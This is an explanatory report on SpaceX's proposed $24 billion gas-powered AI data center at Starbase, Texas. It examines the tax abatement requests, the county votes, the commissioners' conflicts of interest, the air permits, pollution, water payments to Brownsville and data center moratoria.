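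The rules for cities, in the Texas Tax Code's *Municipal Tax Abatement Agreement*, set the main limits:

- An agreement can last no more than ten years.
- It can cover land, buildings and the equipment on the site. In an AI data center, the computers are usually worth more than the buildings.
- The owner must promise specific improvements or repairs.
- The city can waive tax only on value added to the land and buildings after the year of signing, and cannot waive it on equipment that was there before the agreement's term began.

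State law also requires a clause that lets the city recover lost tax if the owner fails to build what it promised, but does not require a minimum number of jobs.

Starbase cannot abate school taxes, which are probably the largest part of the property tax bill. When SpaceX sought tax relief for a chip plant elsewhere in Texas, it wrote that property taxes, especially school taxes, were its "single largest recurring cost differential" with rival locations, according to Texas Scorecard's *SpaceX Requests Tax Break for Chip Manufacturing Facility*. School tax relief is available through a separate state program, and both the governor and the school district must agree to it.

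Local boards sometimes refuse tax breaks. In March the school board in Point Isabel, across the ship channel from Starbase, unanimously rejected a $160 million tax break for a gas export terminal, according to KRGV's *Point Isabel ISD rejects $160 million tax break for Texas LNG project* (2026). New money for schools is therefore one of SpaceX's safer promises in Texas, although a district with more taxable property receives less state aid, so the state would in effect keep part of the gain.

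### What the city has disclosed

Starbase posted its hearing notice on Friday 6 November, according to *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026). In the notice, the city describes the project as a gas-fired power plant and "super-compute facility", and says it may expand beyond the initial $24 billion. The city invites the public to speak about an abatement agreement under chapter 312, and about a related economic development agreement under chapter 380 of the Local Government Code.

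The notice does not give the size or length of the tax break. Giella reported a full abatement for ten years but gave no source, and city officials declined to comment to her. Her figures are plausible because ten years is the legal maximum and SpaceX asked Cameron County for the same terms, but they will remain unconfirmed until the city publishes the agreement.

Starbase has not necessarily broken any rule by leaving the terms out. State law requires 30 days' notice, which must include the owner and applicant, the reinvestment zone, and a general description of the improvements and their estimated cost. Grimes County's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026), issued before a vote on SpaceX's chip plant, likewise starts with the applicant and the zone. A resident who reads only Starbase's notice can learn that the proposed tax break is for a $24 billion project, but not how much the city would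 give up.

The economic development agreement could matter as much as the abatement. Chapter 380 lets a city give or lend public money to a business, and it has no ten-year limit. Starbase could use the agreement to add to SpaceX's tax break, for instance by refunding sales tax, or to reduce it by requiring payments in lieu of taxes. A 100 percent abatement is worth much less to SpaceX if it comes with a large yearly payment, so judging the vote requires seeing both documents.

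SpaceX also has a reason to want the agreement signed this month. Texas appraises property as of 1 January each year. If the parties sign in December 2026, the site's value on 1 January 2026 stays taxable, but if they sign in January 2027, the taxable value is that of 1 January 2027, including whatever SpaceX has built by then. SpaceX says construction is well under way, so the difference could be substantial.

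### How Cameron County turned down the same project

SpaceX applied to Cameron County for a separate abatement on 15 October and revised the proposal on 9 November (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026, *Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX's $24B data center*). It asked for a ten-year abatement of all county property tax, Edwards wrote, citing the Brownsville Herald. SpaceX forecast about 500 permanent jobs and 5,550 construction jobs in its application, Marigny reported.

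On 17 November the commissioners were deciding only whether to publish notice of a hearing on 29 December. *SpaceX's old tax breaks in Cameron County expired last year* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026), an article from the week before, had reported that SpaceX was expected to have a second decade of county tax breaks by the end of the year. But after several hours in closed session, the commissioners voted 3-2 against publishing the notice.

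County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr., who heads the commissioners court, and Commissioner Joey Lopez voted to continue. Lopez told KRGV, a local television station, that he wanted to "review numbers" first and that the commissioners could still have said no at the second meeting. His procedural point is fair, because by stopping when they did, the majority gave up the chance to examine SpaceX's payments in public and perhaps bargain for larger ones. The long discussion took place behind closed doors, so residents learned little about why the majority refused.

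The majority did not oppose all tax breaks, at least in June, when the same court approved a 95 percent abatement for Saronic Technologies, a defense company considering a $3.2 billion shipyard at the Port of Brownsville. All the commissioners present voted in favor, and two were absent. The Texas Tribune (2026) valued the abatement at $211 million over 20 years, while KRGV's *Cameron County approves 95% tax break for proposed AI shipbuilding project* (2026) gave its length as ten years.

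Saronic had promised 10,000 jobs over ten years, about twenty times as many permanent jobs as SpaceX. SpaceX had already started work, but Saronic was still considering a site in Virginia, so the county had some reason to think that the tax break could affect Saronic's choice.

After the vote, SpaceX defended its offer but did not announce that it would cancel or move the campus. It said it was still interested in talking to local governments about long-term tax revenue. The county could consider a new request, but the current one has lapsed.

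### What the tax break is worth

SpaceX estimated that the campus would have a taxable value of $13.8 billion in its first year. Texas governments express their tax rates in dollars per $100 of value:

tax = taxable value ÷ 100 × rate

Each 10 cents of tax rate would therefore bring in $13.8 million in the first year. A city rate of 20 cents would bring in $27.6 million, and a county rate of 40 cents would bring in $55.2 million. These two rates are round numbers for illustration, because both governments will set new rates several times before a ten-year agreement ends.

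The value after the first year is harder to predict. SpaceX mainly argued to the county that computers lose value quickly, so the ordinary tax would start high and then fall, while its yearly payments would be steady. The company warned that without such an arrangement, the county could face swings in revenue and in everyone else's tax rates.

The table tests that argument with a 40-cent rate. In one case, SpaceX buys no new equipment and the taxable value falls by 25 percent a year. In the other, new equipment keeps the value at $13.8 billion. The flat payment of $20 million is what SpaceX agreed to pay Grimes County each year for its chip plant.

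| Year | Tax if value falls 25% a year | Tax if value stays constant | Flat payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55 million | $55 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $31 million | $55 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $17 million | $55 million | $20 million |
| 10 | $4 million | $55 million | $20 million |
| Ten-year total | $208 million | $552 million | $200 million |

If SpaceX never replaced its computers, the flat payment would bring in almost as much as the tax and would be much easier to budget with. A county that spent all $55 million of the first year's tax revenue would have to replace $24 million of it by the third year. But if SpaceX kept the campus up to date, the flat payment would bring in little more than a third of what the tax would.

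SpaceX seems more likely to replace its chips often, because a company that rents out computing capacity has to offer chips that customers want. SpaceX also said that the abatement was meant to "incentivize continued investment". The steady payment would protect the county mainly if SpaceX let the campus age, and would mostly benefit SpaceX if the company keeps investing as advertised.

A county could protect itself against both outcomes by demanding a minimum yearly payment plus ordinary tax on any value above a set amount. It could also collect the full tax and use the surplus from the early years to build a reserve or pay off debt, which would deal with the swings without an abatement.

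By the same numbers, if the value fell by 25 percent a year and the county received no payments, the abatement would cost $208 million, or roughly $416,000 for each of SpaceX's 500 permanent jobs. Saronic's abatement has a similar total value but works out to about $21,000 for each promised job. SpaceX's payments would lower its cost per job, and neither company's forecast is certain.

### Two earlier deals with SpaceX

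The Grimes County agreement is the best available guide to what SpaceX might offer. On 3 June 2026, commissioners in this largely rural county northwest of Houston voted 4-1 for a complete property tax abatement on Terafab, a chip plant planned by SpaceX and Tesla. According to Tolomia (2026), in *SpaceX wins a Texas county tax break*, SpaceX will pay $10 million upfront and then $20 million a year for 35 years, a total of $710 million.

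Whether this is a good price depends on how much SpaceX builds. The project's headline cost is $55 billion, and a SpaceX executive told the commissioners it would create about 1,800 jobs. But the company has acknowledged in a securities filing that it might achieve Terafab's goals late or not at all, Tolomia reported. If the taxable property came to only $5 billion, $20 million a year would equal a tax rate of 40 cents per $100. At $55 billion, it would equal less than 4 cents. The county is guaranteed an income even if the plant stays small, but if the plant succeeds, SpaceX will pay very little tax relative to its value. Inflation also favors SpaceX unless the payments rise with it. At 3 percent a year, the last $20 million would buy what about $7 million buys today.

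County Judge Joe Fauth stressed to ABC13 Houston that the county was guaranteed its $20 million every year, and he said suppliers would follow the plant (*Grimes County grants tax break to SpaceX for proposed facility*, 2026). Musk said the payments would increase the county's tax revenue by about 25 percent. David Tullos, the commissioner who voted no, said the process "hasn't felt like a negotiation, it's felt like a capitulation".

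The public had little information to check either view against. According to WTAW's *Grimes County Commissioners Approve Three SpaceX Agreements*, the county had posted no documents on its website for the abatement, the economic development agreement or the special tax zone that it approved that day. The 35-year term is much longer than chapter 312 allows for an abatement. The county's other agreements may provide the legal basis for the later years, and Starbase could also use its chapter 380 agreement to extend SpaceX's benefits past ten years.

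In an older deal, Cameron County agreed in 2014 to exempt SpaceX from county taxes for ten years on a launch site that the company expected to cost $85 million and create 300 jobs, according to Physics Today's *Texas county grants SpaceX no-tax land deal* (2014). The abatement ended in 2025. SpaceX reported to the county that by 2024 it had invested more than $3 billion at Starbase and had more than 3,400 employees and contractors there.

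Supporters of abatements can reasonably point to those figures, since SpaceX created more than eleven times the jobs it had forecast. But SpaceX also invested about 35 times its first estimate, so an abatement covering everything on the site would have cost the county far more than anyone expected in 2014. The Starbase commissioners face the same question of scope, because the city's notice mentions future expansion. An abatement limited to the first $24 billion would leave later phases taxable.

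### Whether SpaceX needs the tax break to build

An abatement can leave everyone better off if it brings in a project the area would otherwise have lost. The city or county gives up tax it would never have received, while residents get jobs and the school district gets a larger tax base. If the company would have come anyway, the abatement just transfers money to it. Most of the argument over abatements is about how often each of these happens.

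Economists usually find that incentives change a minority of companies' decisions about where to locate or expand. Timothy Bartik of the W.E. Upjohn Institute, a research center in Michigan, reviewed the evidence in 2018 and estimated that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them. The estimate is an average across many kinds of business, and a very large abatement for a company with several good sites could have more effect.

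If there was a 25 percent chance that SpaceX would leave without an abatement, which is his upper figure, the county could expect to collect 75 percent of the tax on average by refusing one. That would be $156 million over ten years if the property's value fell each year, or $414 million if it stayed constant. A guaranteed $200 million would beat the lower amount but not the higher one. A complete abatement with no payments would leave the county worse off than refusing in both cases, unless the jobs and the tax revenue after the tenth year made up the difference.

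For Starbase the chance looks lower than 25 percent. SpaceX has begun construction, has a state air permit and did not withdraw when the county refused. Rockets and a data center beside the company's headquarters are also harder to move than a project that is still only planned. The tax is small compared with the project. Even at $55 million a year, it would equal about 16 hours of revenue for SpaceX's AI business at its third-quarter rate.

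SpaceX's best answer is the argument Musk made in June about Terafab, that ordinary property tax on expensive chip-making machines would leave it at a permanent disadvantage against plants in other countries. Data centers also contain expensive equipment, and SpaceX could put its next computers wherever they are taxed least. This reasoning applies better to future expansion than to the first $24 billion. It also raises a question of fairness. Andrew McVeigh of Texans for Fiscal Responsibility, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, told Texas Scorecard that if property tax is a burden for SpaceX, "it's true for homeowners and other business owners as well".

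The record of other data centers supports the critics. The Texas Tribune examined 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers in the state and found that the agreements guaranteed 465 jobs in total, while cities and counties gave up $1 billion in taxes, or more than $2 million per guaranteed job. About half the agreements had no job requirement. The centers may employ many more people than they guaranteed, but a local government can enforce only what is in the contract.

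SpaceX also applied this year for $7.5 million in state sales tax refunds, according to The Border Chronicle's *Who Pays for Brownsville's Industrial and Tech Boom?* In January, the city of Starbase was helping SpaceX apply for a state refund while crews were already building the company's expansion there, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

### Two commissioners on the company's payroll

Mayor Bobby Peden and Commissioner Jordan Buss are senior SpaceX employees. In most Texas cities, officials in their position would have to abstain.

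Chapter 171 of the Local Government Code covers officials with a "substantial interest" in a business. An official has such an interest if more than 10 percent of their income in the previous year came from the business, and Peden and Buss almost certainly meet that test through their salaries. According to the Texas Attorney General's summary, the official must file an affidavit describing the interest before the vote, and must abstain if the decision would have a special economic effect on the business that is distinct from its effect on the public. A tax break for SpaceX would clearly have such an effect.

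The Texas Local Government Code's *Affidavit and Abstention from Voting Required* makes an exception to the abstention rule when a majority of the governing body has to file affidavits of similar interests on the same matter and does file them. Peden and Buss are two of the three members at Starbase, so the exception allows both to vote, but only if both file.

Without the exception, Starbase could never grant SpaceX a tax break. The tax code requires approval by a majority of all the members of a city's governing body, and Lois Wallace is the only commissioner who does not work for SpaceX, so she could not approve the abatement alone if her two colleagues had to abstain. Some people would consider that the right outcome, but the legislature chose to let conflicted bodies act as long as their members disclose the conflict. The rule is therefore weaker when more commissioners have a conflict,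 since one would have to abstain but two can vote and approve the abatement themselves.

The tax code also bars a city from granting an abatement on property that a member of its governing body owns or leases. The site belongs to SpaceX, not to Peden or Buss, and owning shares in a company does not make a person the owner of its land, so this exclusion does not appear to apply.

Texas law also requires a separate vote on any budget item dedicated to a contract with a business in which a member of the governing body has a substantial interest. This could apply if the economic development agreement committed Starbase to spend money on SpaceX. A separate vote would make the spending easier to see, but the majority exception also applies to that vote.

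The commissioners' official biographies list their SpaceX jobs, but the city has not publicly explained how it will handle the conflict of interest. Filing affidavits is the legal minimum. The commission could also publish both agreements before the hearing and pay for an independent estimate of their cost, so that Wallace and the public would not have to rely on the company's figures alone.

The conflict of interest would continue after the vote. If SpaceX missed a deadline or built less than it promised, the city would have to decide whether to recover the lost tax. As long as SpaceX employees held a majority, they would be enforcing a contract against their employer.

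### Who would lose the money

When a city waives a company's tax, other taxpayers usually pay more or receive fewer services. Starbase is unusual because SpaceX employees created and run the city, and the company is by far its most important property owner. The abatement would let SpaceX keep tax money, much of which the city would otherwise spend on streets, policing and other services for SpaceX and its staff.

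The abatement poses the most risk to the few Starbase property owners who do not work for SpaceX. If the campus needed more city services and paid no tax toward them, the commission could charge those owners a higher rate or cut services. Cuts could also hurt employees who live in the city, although SpaceX has its own reasons to keep them satisfied.

The city may not need much of the revenue. Starbase had about 500 residents when it incorporated in 2025. A rate of 10 cents on the campus would raise about $27,600 a year per resident, far more than most cities spend. The commissioners could give SpaceX much of the same benefit by setting a very low tax rate for everyone, which would also protect the other property owners.

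For people elsewhere in Cameron County, the vote matters less than the one their own commissioners took in November. Starbase's city tax does not fund their services, although Brownsville residents would have benefited from city tax on the campus if their city had kept the land. The county's tax, which remains in force, pays for services far beyond Starbase. SpaceX could win a complete abatement on 9 December and still pay a large amount to the county and the schools, though not toward Starbase's own budget.

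Unlike a low tax rate, an abatement would protect SpaceX if the commission or the law changes. Newly elected commissioners could raise the rate, but a signed agreement would bind them for its full term. State Senator Judith Zaffirini has filed a bill to bar local governments from granting abatements to data centers, Hiar and Webb reported, and the legislature convenes on 12 January. The Texas constitution forbids laws that impair existing contracts, so a ban passed in 2027 would be much less likely to affect an agreement signed on 9 December than one still under discussion.

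## The gas plant at Starbase and the costs that stay local

SpaceX's claim that its Texas campus will "stand on its own" depends on on-site generation, a power plant that supplies the campus directly instead of through the public grid. If the campus takes nothing from the grid, no utility has to build lines or buy electricity for it, so other customers can't be charged those costs. The argument is sound as long as SpaceX stays off the grid, but it covers only electricity. The plant will still burn gas, and the campus will still need water, roads and housing for its workers.

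### Staying off the grid

The turbine plant that Texas has approved would have no grid connection, according to a Politico report cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026). SpaceX had a practical reason to do without a connection, which Hiar and Webb expected to take years. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, now studies proposed data centers in groups. Hiar and Webb reported that the first group, whose deadline passed in July, will receive all the grid's spare capacity until 2032.

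SpaceX could still connect to the grid eventually, since an air permit does not stop a company from applying. Even a connection used only for backup would cost money, because the utility has to keep lines and power plants ready for a customer that rarely buys power. Other customers would pay part of that cost unless SpaceX's standby charges covered it.

SpaceX may well want a backup once it replaces its initial 35 small turbines with eight large ones, as it plans to do. If the largest of the 35 failed, the campus would lose less than 4 percent of its supply, but if one of the eight failed, it would lose an eighth. To keep running after losing a large turbine, without batteries or other spare capacity, the campus could use only about 620 MW of the eight turbines' 708 MW.

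Senate Bill 6, a Texas law passed in 2025, was written for data centers that use the grid and applies mainly to customers that want to connect 75 MW or more. These customers must pay for studies, show financial commitment and accept being cut off in a grid emergency. The rules don't apply to a campus with no grid connection, but SpaceX would have to meet them if it applied to connect later.

Staying off the grid also removes a possible benefit, because SpaceX would pay nothing toward a Texas utility's fixed costs. The household in the earlier example would still pay $150 a month for electricity, unless the campus affected the price of gas.

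### How large the plant could become

The plant Texas approved is probably much too small for the campus SpaceX wants to build. On 13 November, three days before it received the permit, SpaceX asked the state to let it use about 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells. Bloomberg obtained the document through a public records request. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) gives a rounded figure of 4 GW.

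| Equipment | Number of units | Total capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary mobile turbines | 35 | About 748 MW | Permit issued 16 November |
| Permanent turbines, to replace the mobile ones | 8 | About 708 MW | Covered by the same permit |
| Fuel cells | About 13,000, at 325 kilowatts each | About 4,300 MW | Requested 13 November |

The 35 turbines could supply about 17 percent as much power as the fuel cells. SpaceX's two data centers in the Memphis area have about 1 GW of computing capacity, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports* (2026). Musk told investors in October that the company planned to build at least 10 GW in 2027 across all its sites. The turbines seem sufficient for an early phase in Texas, but not for a campus that needs more than 4 GW.

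SpaceX told the state that the campus would train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of data center satellites. The permit request does not mean that SpaceX has bought the fuel cells, and neither SpaceX nor Bloom has confirmed a contract. It is unclear whether the fuel cells would replace the turbines, add to them or serve a later phase.

A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom says its cells use less water and pollute the air less than turbines do, so the neighbors could get cleaner air if fuel cells replace the turbines, but not if the plant uses both.

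### Whether the campus could raise gas prices

A simple gas turbine burns roughly 10 cubic feet of gas for each kWh it generates. At full output, the 750 MW plant would use about 180 million cubic feet a day. The fuel cells would be more efficient, but 4.3 GW of them would need around 700 million a day. The United States produces more than 100 billion cubic feet a day, so even the larger amount is less than 1 percent of that and would have little effect on the national price.

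The combined demand of many such campuses could matter more. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, counted 24 GW of on-site gas plants that already have permits to power Texas data centers, compared with about 84 GW for all the gas plants now operating in the state. If developers built all 24 GW and ran it constantly, it would burn more than 5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, around 5 percent of national production. That could raise gas prices noticeably, although only about 3 GW is operating or under construction. Gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity in Texas, so more expensive gas would also raise the bills of people on the grid.

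The gas supply in an emergency is a more immediate concern. In February 2021, freezing weather cut gas production across Texas just as homes and power plants needed more, and many people lost electricity. In a similar storm, an off-grid campus could compete with the grid's power plants for gas, and ERCOT could not free up that gas by disconnecting the campus. Who ran short would depend on gas contracts and the state's rules for rationing fuel.

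Hiar and Webb reported that SpaceX is building an eight-mile gas pipeline to Starbase, due to open in January. Gas analyst Sergio Chapa wrote that its capacity pointed to either many more launches or other uses for gas at the site. Voltgrid News found no account of where the gas for 4.3 GW of fuel cells would come from.

### What the state reviewed

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issued the air permit on 16 November, as it resumed the data center permits that Governor Greg Abbott had ordered it to pause. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported the change the next day. The permit allows 35 gas turbines with a capacity of 750 MW and up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Edwards.

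SpaceX used a standard permit for electric generating units. The state sets the permit's conditions in advance, and a company registers a plant by showing that it meets them. The fee was $900, according to *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) by The 956 Report, a local news site that obtained the filing. In the filing, SpaceX described its main business at the site as power generation and did not mention a data center, but it entered an industry code for computer processing.

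People can comment on a standard permit when the state drafts it, but usually not when a company uses it for a particular plant. Texas has let data centers start hundreds of new pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026). People in Brownsville had no hearing on the turbines comparable to the one on 9 December, where they can speak about SpaceX's taxes.

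The process is also fast. An expert told Inside Climate News that many gas projects of up to 500 MW for data centers have received permits within a month. On 23 December, one developer near San Antonio applied to install 519 MW of gas generators, and it received its permit 22 days later. SpaceX waited 69 days, but the governor's pause was in force for most of that time.

Standard permits hold every company to the same published limits and avoid long hearings that might change nothing at a well-controlled plant. But because their terms are written for the whole state, they can't reflect who lives downwind of a particular site or what other plants are nearby.

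### Air pollution

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns at high temperatures. They irritate the lungs and can make asthma worse. In sunlight they react with other pollutants to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. They also help form fine particles that people can breathe deep into their lungs.

SpaceX set its limit for nitrogen oxides 1.14 tons, or less than half a percent, below a federal threshold of 250 tons a year. A plant of this kind that could emit more would need a much fuller review, with modeling of the local air, a study of the best available pollution controls and a chance for the public to comment. Companies may legally accept a limit to avoid that review, and the limit restricts what they can emit.

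The limit is strict for a plant of this size. To run at full power all year, the turbines would have to emit less than a tenth of a pound of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. Mobile turbines without catalytic exhaust treatment often emit at least five times as much, and at five times the limit the plant would use up its yearly allowance in 73 days. SpaceX's filing includes exhaust treatment, so the limit should be achievable. Meeting it will depend on that equipment working nearly all the time and on someone checking the measurements.

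Federal rules do not let a company avoid the fuller review by splitting one project into parts. If regulators treated the turbines and the fuel cells as a single project, even two more tons of nitrogen oxides a year would put it over the 250-ton threshold. SpaceX could argue that the fuel cells would replace the turbines or belong to a separate, later phase.

A car that emits 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile and travels 12,000 miles a year produces about 2.4 kilograms a year. The SpaceX plant's limit equals the yearly emissions of about 94,000 such cars, released in one place.

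The campus will also be near other gas plants. In July the state approved a 248 MW plant aboard a ship that will stay moored in the Brownsville Ship Channel. It could emit more than 1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Floating gas power plant aboard moored ship in South Texas gets permit* (2026). SpaceX's turbines have about three times the capacity, so at the same rate they could emit more than 3 million tons. The harm from greenhouse gases is not concentrated nearby, but the ship's engines and SpaceX's turbines would also release nitrogen oxides into the same local air. Residents cannot learn from separate permits how much pollution they will breathe from all the plants together.

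Gas plants also emit local pollutants other than nitrogen oxides. The 519 MW project near San Antonio may emit 133 tons of particulate matter a year and 10 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Its generators differ from SpaceX's turbines, so the amounts at Starbase could be quite different. A limit on nitrogen oxides alone would not control either substance.

The South Texas Environmental Justice Network has announced a protest against the campus, Occhino reported. It argues that the project would pollute the air, use up water and raise residents' energy bills. The argument about bills is the weakest while SpaceX stays off the grid, because the project could then raise bills only by pushing up gas prices or by connecting to the grid later. The objection to air pollution is much stronger, since the permit allows hundreds of tons of it.

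### Water and the payment to Brownsville

SpaceX has agreed to pay Brownsville up to $220 million for water and wastewater projects. The $200 million figure sometimes given is too low. The city's announcement in Water Online, *COB Approves Water Infrastructure MOU To Support Long-Term Community Growth, 444-Acre Disannexation*, lists $40 million at the start and six quarterly payments of $30 million. The city will receive the money as the projects reach agreed milestones, so the full amount is not guaranteed.

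The payment was part of the 29 August deal in which Brownsville removed the campus site from its city limits. The Texas Tribune reported that the money will help pay for two projects, one to reclaim about 8 million gallons of wastewater a day and another to expand a regional water plant by about 10 million gallons a day. Brownsville now uses about 21 million gallons a day and takes 70 percent of it from the Rio Grande.

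Mayor John Cowen Jr. said the projects could reduce or end the city's dependence on the river. The 18 million gallons of new supply would be enough to replace the river water, with about 3 million left over. But growth could quickly use up that margin. SpaceX already uses about 2 million gallons a day across all its operations, equal to nearly a tenth of Brownsville's consumption.

The agreement does not reserve any of the new water for SpaceX. Sheila McCorkle, the SpaceX vice president who later signed the Arizona permit application, told the city commissioners that the company was "in line like everyone else". This protects residents from a special claim on the supply, but the payment also does not limit how much SpaceX can use. County staff in Arizona have proposed a cap of 15 acre-feet a year, while the Brownsville agreement has no comparable limit for the Texas campus, which will need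 water for its staff and possibly for its turbines and cooling.

The money still helps Cowen's city, which can build the projects without competing for grants or taking out loans that customers would have repaid through their water bills. But SpaceX agreed to pay for construction, not for the electricity, filters and staff the plants will need every year for decades.

In return, Brownsville gave up the power to tax the site and to decide what SpaceX builds there. If the campus reached the $13.8 billion value that SpaceX forecast for its first year, an illustrative city tax of 60 cents per $100 would raise about $83 million a year. The maximum payment is less than three years of that revenue. But Brownsville might have offered its own tax break, or SpaceX might have built elsewhere. McCorkle told the commissioners that the company would look at its other locations if they refused.

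The commissioners had little chance to make this comparison. SpaceX proposed the deal about a week and a half before the vote and said the offer would expire on the day of the vote. Cowen called it "a take it or leave it deal" and said he would have liked another month or two. He thought SpaceX would use the property to move Starship rockets to barges. In a video cited by the San Antonio Current, an activist complained that after six hours of meeting, the public still did not know what the company would build. If the city had known it was giving up a $24 billion data center, it might have asked for more.

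### Noise, housing and roads

Turbines run day and night, and the state's air permit does not limit their noise. The site lies between the Brownsville landfill and other industrial land, so it has fewer homes nearby than many data centers do. But if the noise carried, Brownsville could not use its zoning powers to address it, because the land now belongs to Starbase. Residents would have to complain to Starbase's city commission, where SpaceX employees have a majority.

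Construction could also push up rents for a few years, because workers who come from elsewhere will need places to stay. That demand could fall when the work ends.

Janie Melendez, the Brownsville schoolteacher, welcomes the work. "There's a lot of people that need jobs in our community," she told the Texas Tribune, in a comment that Occhino quoted. Construction wages can change a family's life even when the job lasts only two years. Far fewer jobs would be permanent, and the agreement with Starbase could require SpaceX to fill some of those locally.

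The state plans to spend $192.4 million on widening Highway 4, the only road to Starbase. The road also serves the launch site and the beach, so the whole cost should not be attributed to the data center. But the campus will add truck and commuter traffic, and generating power on site does not help pay for the road.

Some opponents object to the overall pace of change. Bekah Hinojosa, a local environmental justice organizer, said SpaceX was "rapidly colonizing and changing the entire landscape of Boca Chica", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (2026). At the time, Starbase was seeking to annex about 7,100 more acres. Payments for water or roads would not fully answer that objection, because people who value an undeveloped coast would lose it even if SpaceX covered every public expense.

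### The turbines near Memphis

SpaceX's AI business, xAI, installed gas turbines to power its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. In April, the NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, alleging that they illegally ran 27 turbines in Southaven without an air permit, Gizmodo reported. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP with the Southern Environmental Law Center, had set out the claim in a notice two months earlier.

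Much of the dispute is over what counts as temporary. Regulators in the Memphis area had accepted that turbines could run without a permit for up to a year if the company did not install them permanently. The plaintiffs argue that a large power plant needs a permit before it runs, even if its turbines are on trailers. Their argument makes sense for the people nearby, who breathe the same exhaust either way, but the case depends on what the law exempts.

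Despite the threat of a lawsuit, xAI added 19 turbines between late March and early May, according to reports that Gizmodo cited. While the case was still open, SpaceX then disclosed in the filing for its stock market debut that it planned to invest nearly $3 billion in gas turbines.

The central allegation does not apply to Texas, where SpaceX received a permit. The Texas plant has a yearly limit on nitrogen oxides, and the state can penalize SpaceX for exceeding it. Southaven does not prove that SpaceX will run the Texas turbines illegally.

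SpaceX appears to move quickly. Thomas concluded from satellite images that the company had begun installing the temporary turbines in Texas before it had the permit. Texas generally requires permission before a company starts building a source of air pollution, so the dates could matter, although delivering a mobile turbine is not the same as running it.

Calling turbines "temporary" could cause trouble in Texas too. SpaceX says in its filing that it will remove the 35 mobile turbines as the permanent ones arrive, but it gives no date for either. Starbase could set a date in its economic development agreement and make part of the tax break depend on meeting it.

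## Moratoria and the change of governor in Texas

SpaceX has a permit for its first gas turbines in Texas, but on 19 January 2027 the state gets a governor who campaigned on halting data centers. A moratorium, or temporary halt on approvals, would affect this campus differently depending on who imposed it:

- A city can stop taking applications for projects on land it controls, for a short period that state law limits.
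- A governor can tell state agencies to stop issuing permits, usually by letter.
- The legislature can pass a law that stops approvals across the state for as long as it chooses.

Brownsville and the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, both tried a moratorium in 2026. The legislature has not yet met to consider one.

### How the site left Brownsville

Brownsville was already discussing a halt to data center projects when SpaceX asked the city to release 444 acres from its jurisdiction. In July the city notified residents that an unnamed company wanted to build a data center in Brownsville, and the company withdrew its request after protests, according to a local journalist cited by the San Antonio Current. KRGV's *Brownsville puts data center projects on hold for 90 days* (2026) reported that by 5 August city leaders were considering a 90-day pause while they studied zoning rules. Later that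 month the city commission approved the first reading of an ordinance releasing SpaceX's land, according to Cerca News' *Brownsville Advances Proposal to Disannex 444 Acres in Cameron County* (2026).

The final vote came on Saturday 29 August, three days before a city workshop on the moratorium. Commissioners asked for 72 hours to deliberate, which would have delayed the vote until the day of the workshop, and SpaceX refused. The land left both the city limits and Brownsville's extraterritorial jurisdiction, the area outside a Texas city where the city keeps some control over development. Starbase then annexed the land.

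Brownsville finished its public hearings on the moratorium by 8 October, according to KRGV's *Brownsville advances moratorium on data centers* (2026), and the 90-day moratorium began in early November. It has therefore never applied to the SpaceX site.

Occhino wrote that the city told reporters it had released the land based on the "information and circumstances presented at the time". That is consistent with the meeting, where SpaceX would not tell the commissioners what it planned to build.

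Activists say SpaceX chose the date to escape the moratorium. *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026), a Texas Tribune article, appeared under a headline about "sidestepping" the moratorium, a word that describes the effect but not necessarily the purpose. Reporters have not published any document or statement in which SpaceX gives the moratorium as a reason. According to *Brownsville Commission Agrees To De-Annex Land Acquired By SpaceX*, a report by the radio station KURV, the company's explanation was that Brownsville provided no services to the parcel and that SpaceX could provide them faster and more cheaply.

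There is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that SpaceX wanted to be free of Brownsville's control over data centers. The city had discussed a pause in public for weeks, SpaceX would not wait three days, and it was advertising for data center engineers in the area. But the pause would have delayed the company by only about 90 days. The permanent rules that Brownsville was considering were a much bigger obstacle, because they could have limited a data center to five acres and kept it at least a mile from homes and schools. SpaceX's site is nearly 90 times the five-acre limit.

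Texas cities also cannot repeat a moratorium whenever they like. *'A long game'* (Larned, 2026) reports that Lubbock, where the council began adopting a 90-day pause in September, would have to wait two years before imposing another. One councilman wanted to delay the pause until the legislature had met. Brownsville's pause will expire in early February unless the city extends it, and state lawmakers will probably not have passed anything by then.

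### Abbott's pause and how it ended

In August, Abbott told the state's electricity regulators and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data center seeking a connection. He asked them to collect information on tax incentives, power, water and effects on neighborhoods, and paused new grid connections during the audit. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits, telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of Foxhall's Texas Tribune article.

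*Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that despite the pause, two watchdog groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The agency said it had suspended the permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, which suggests the system had been clearing some applications before any employee could check whether they were for a data center.

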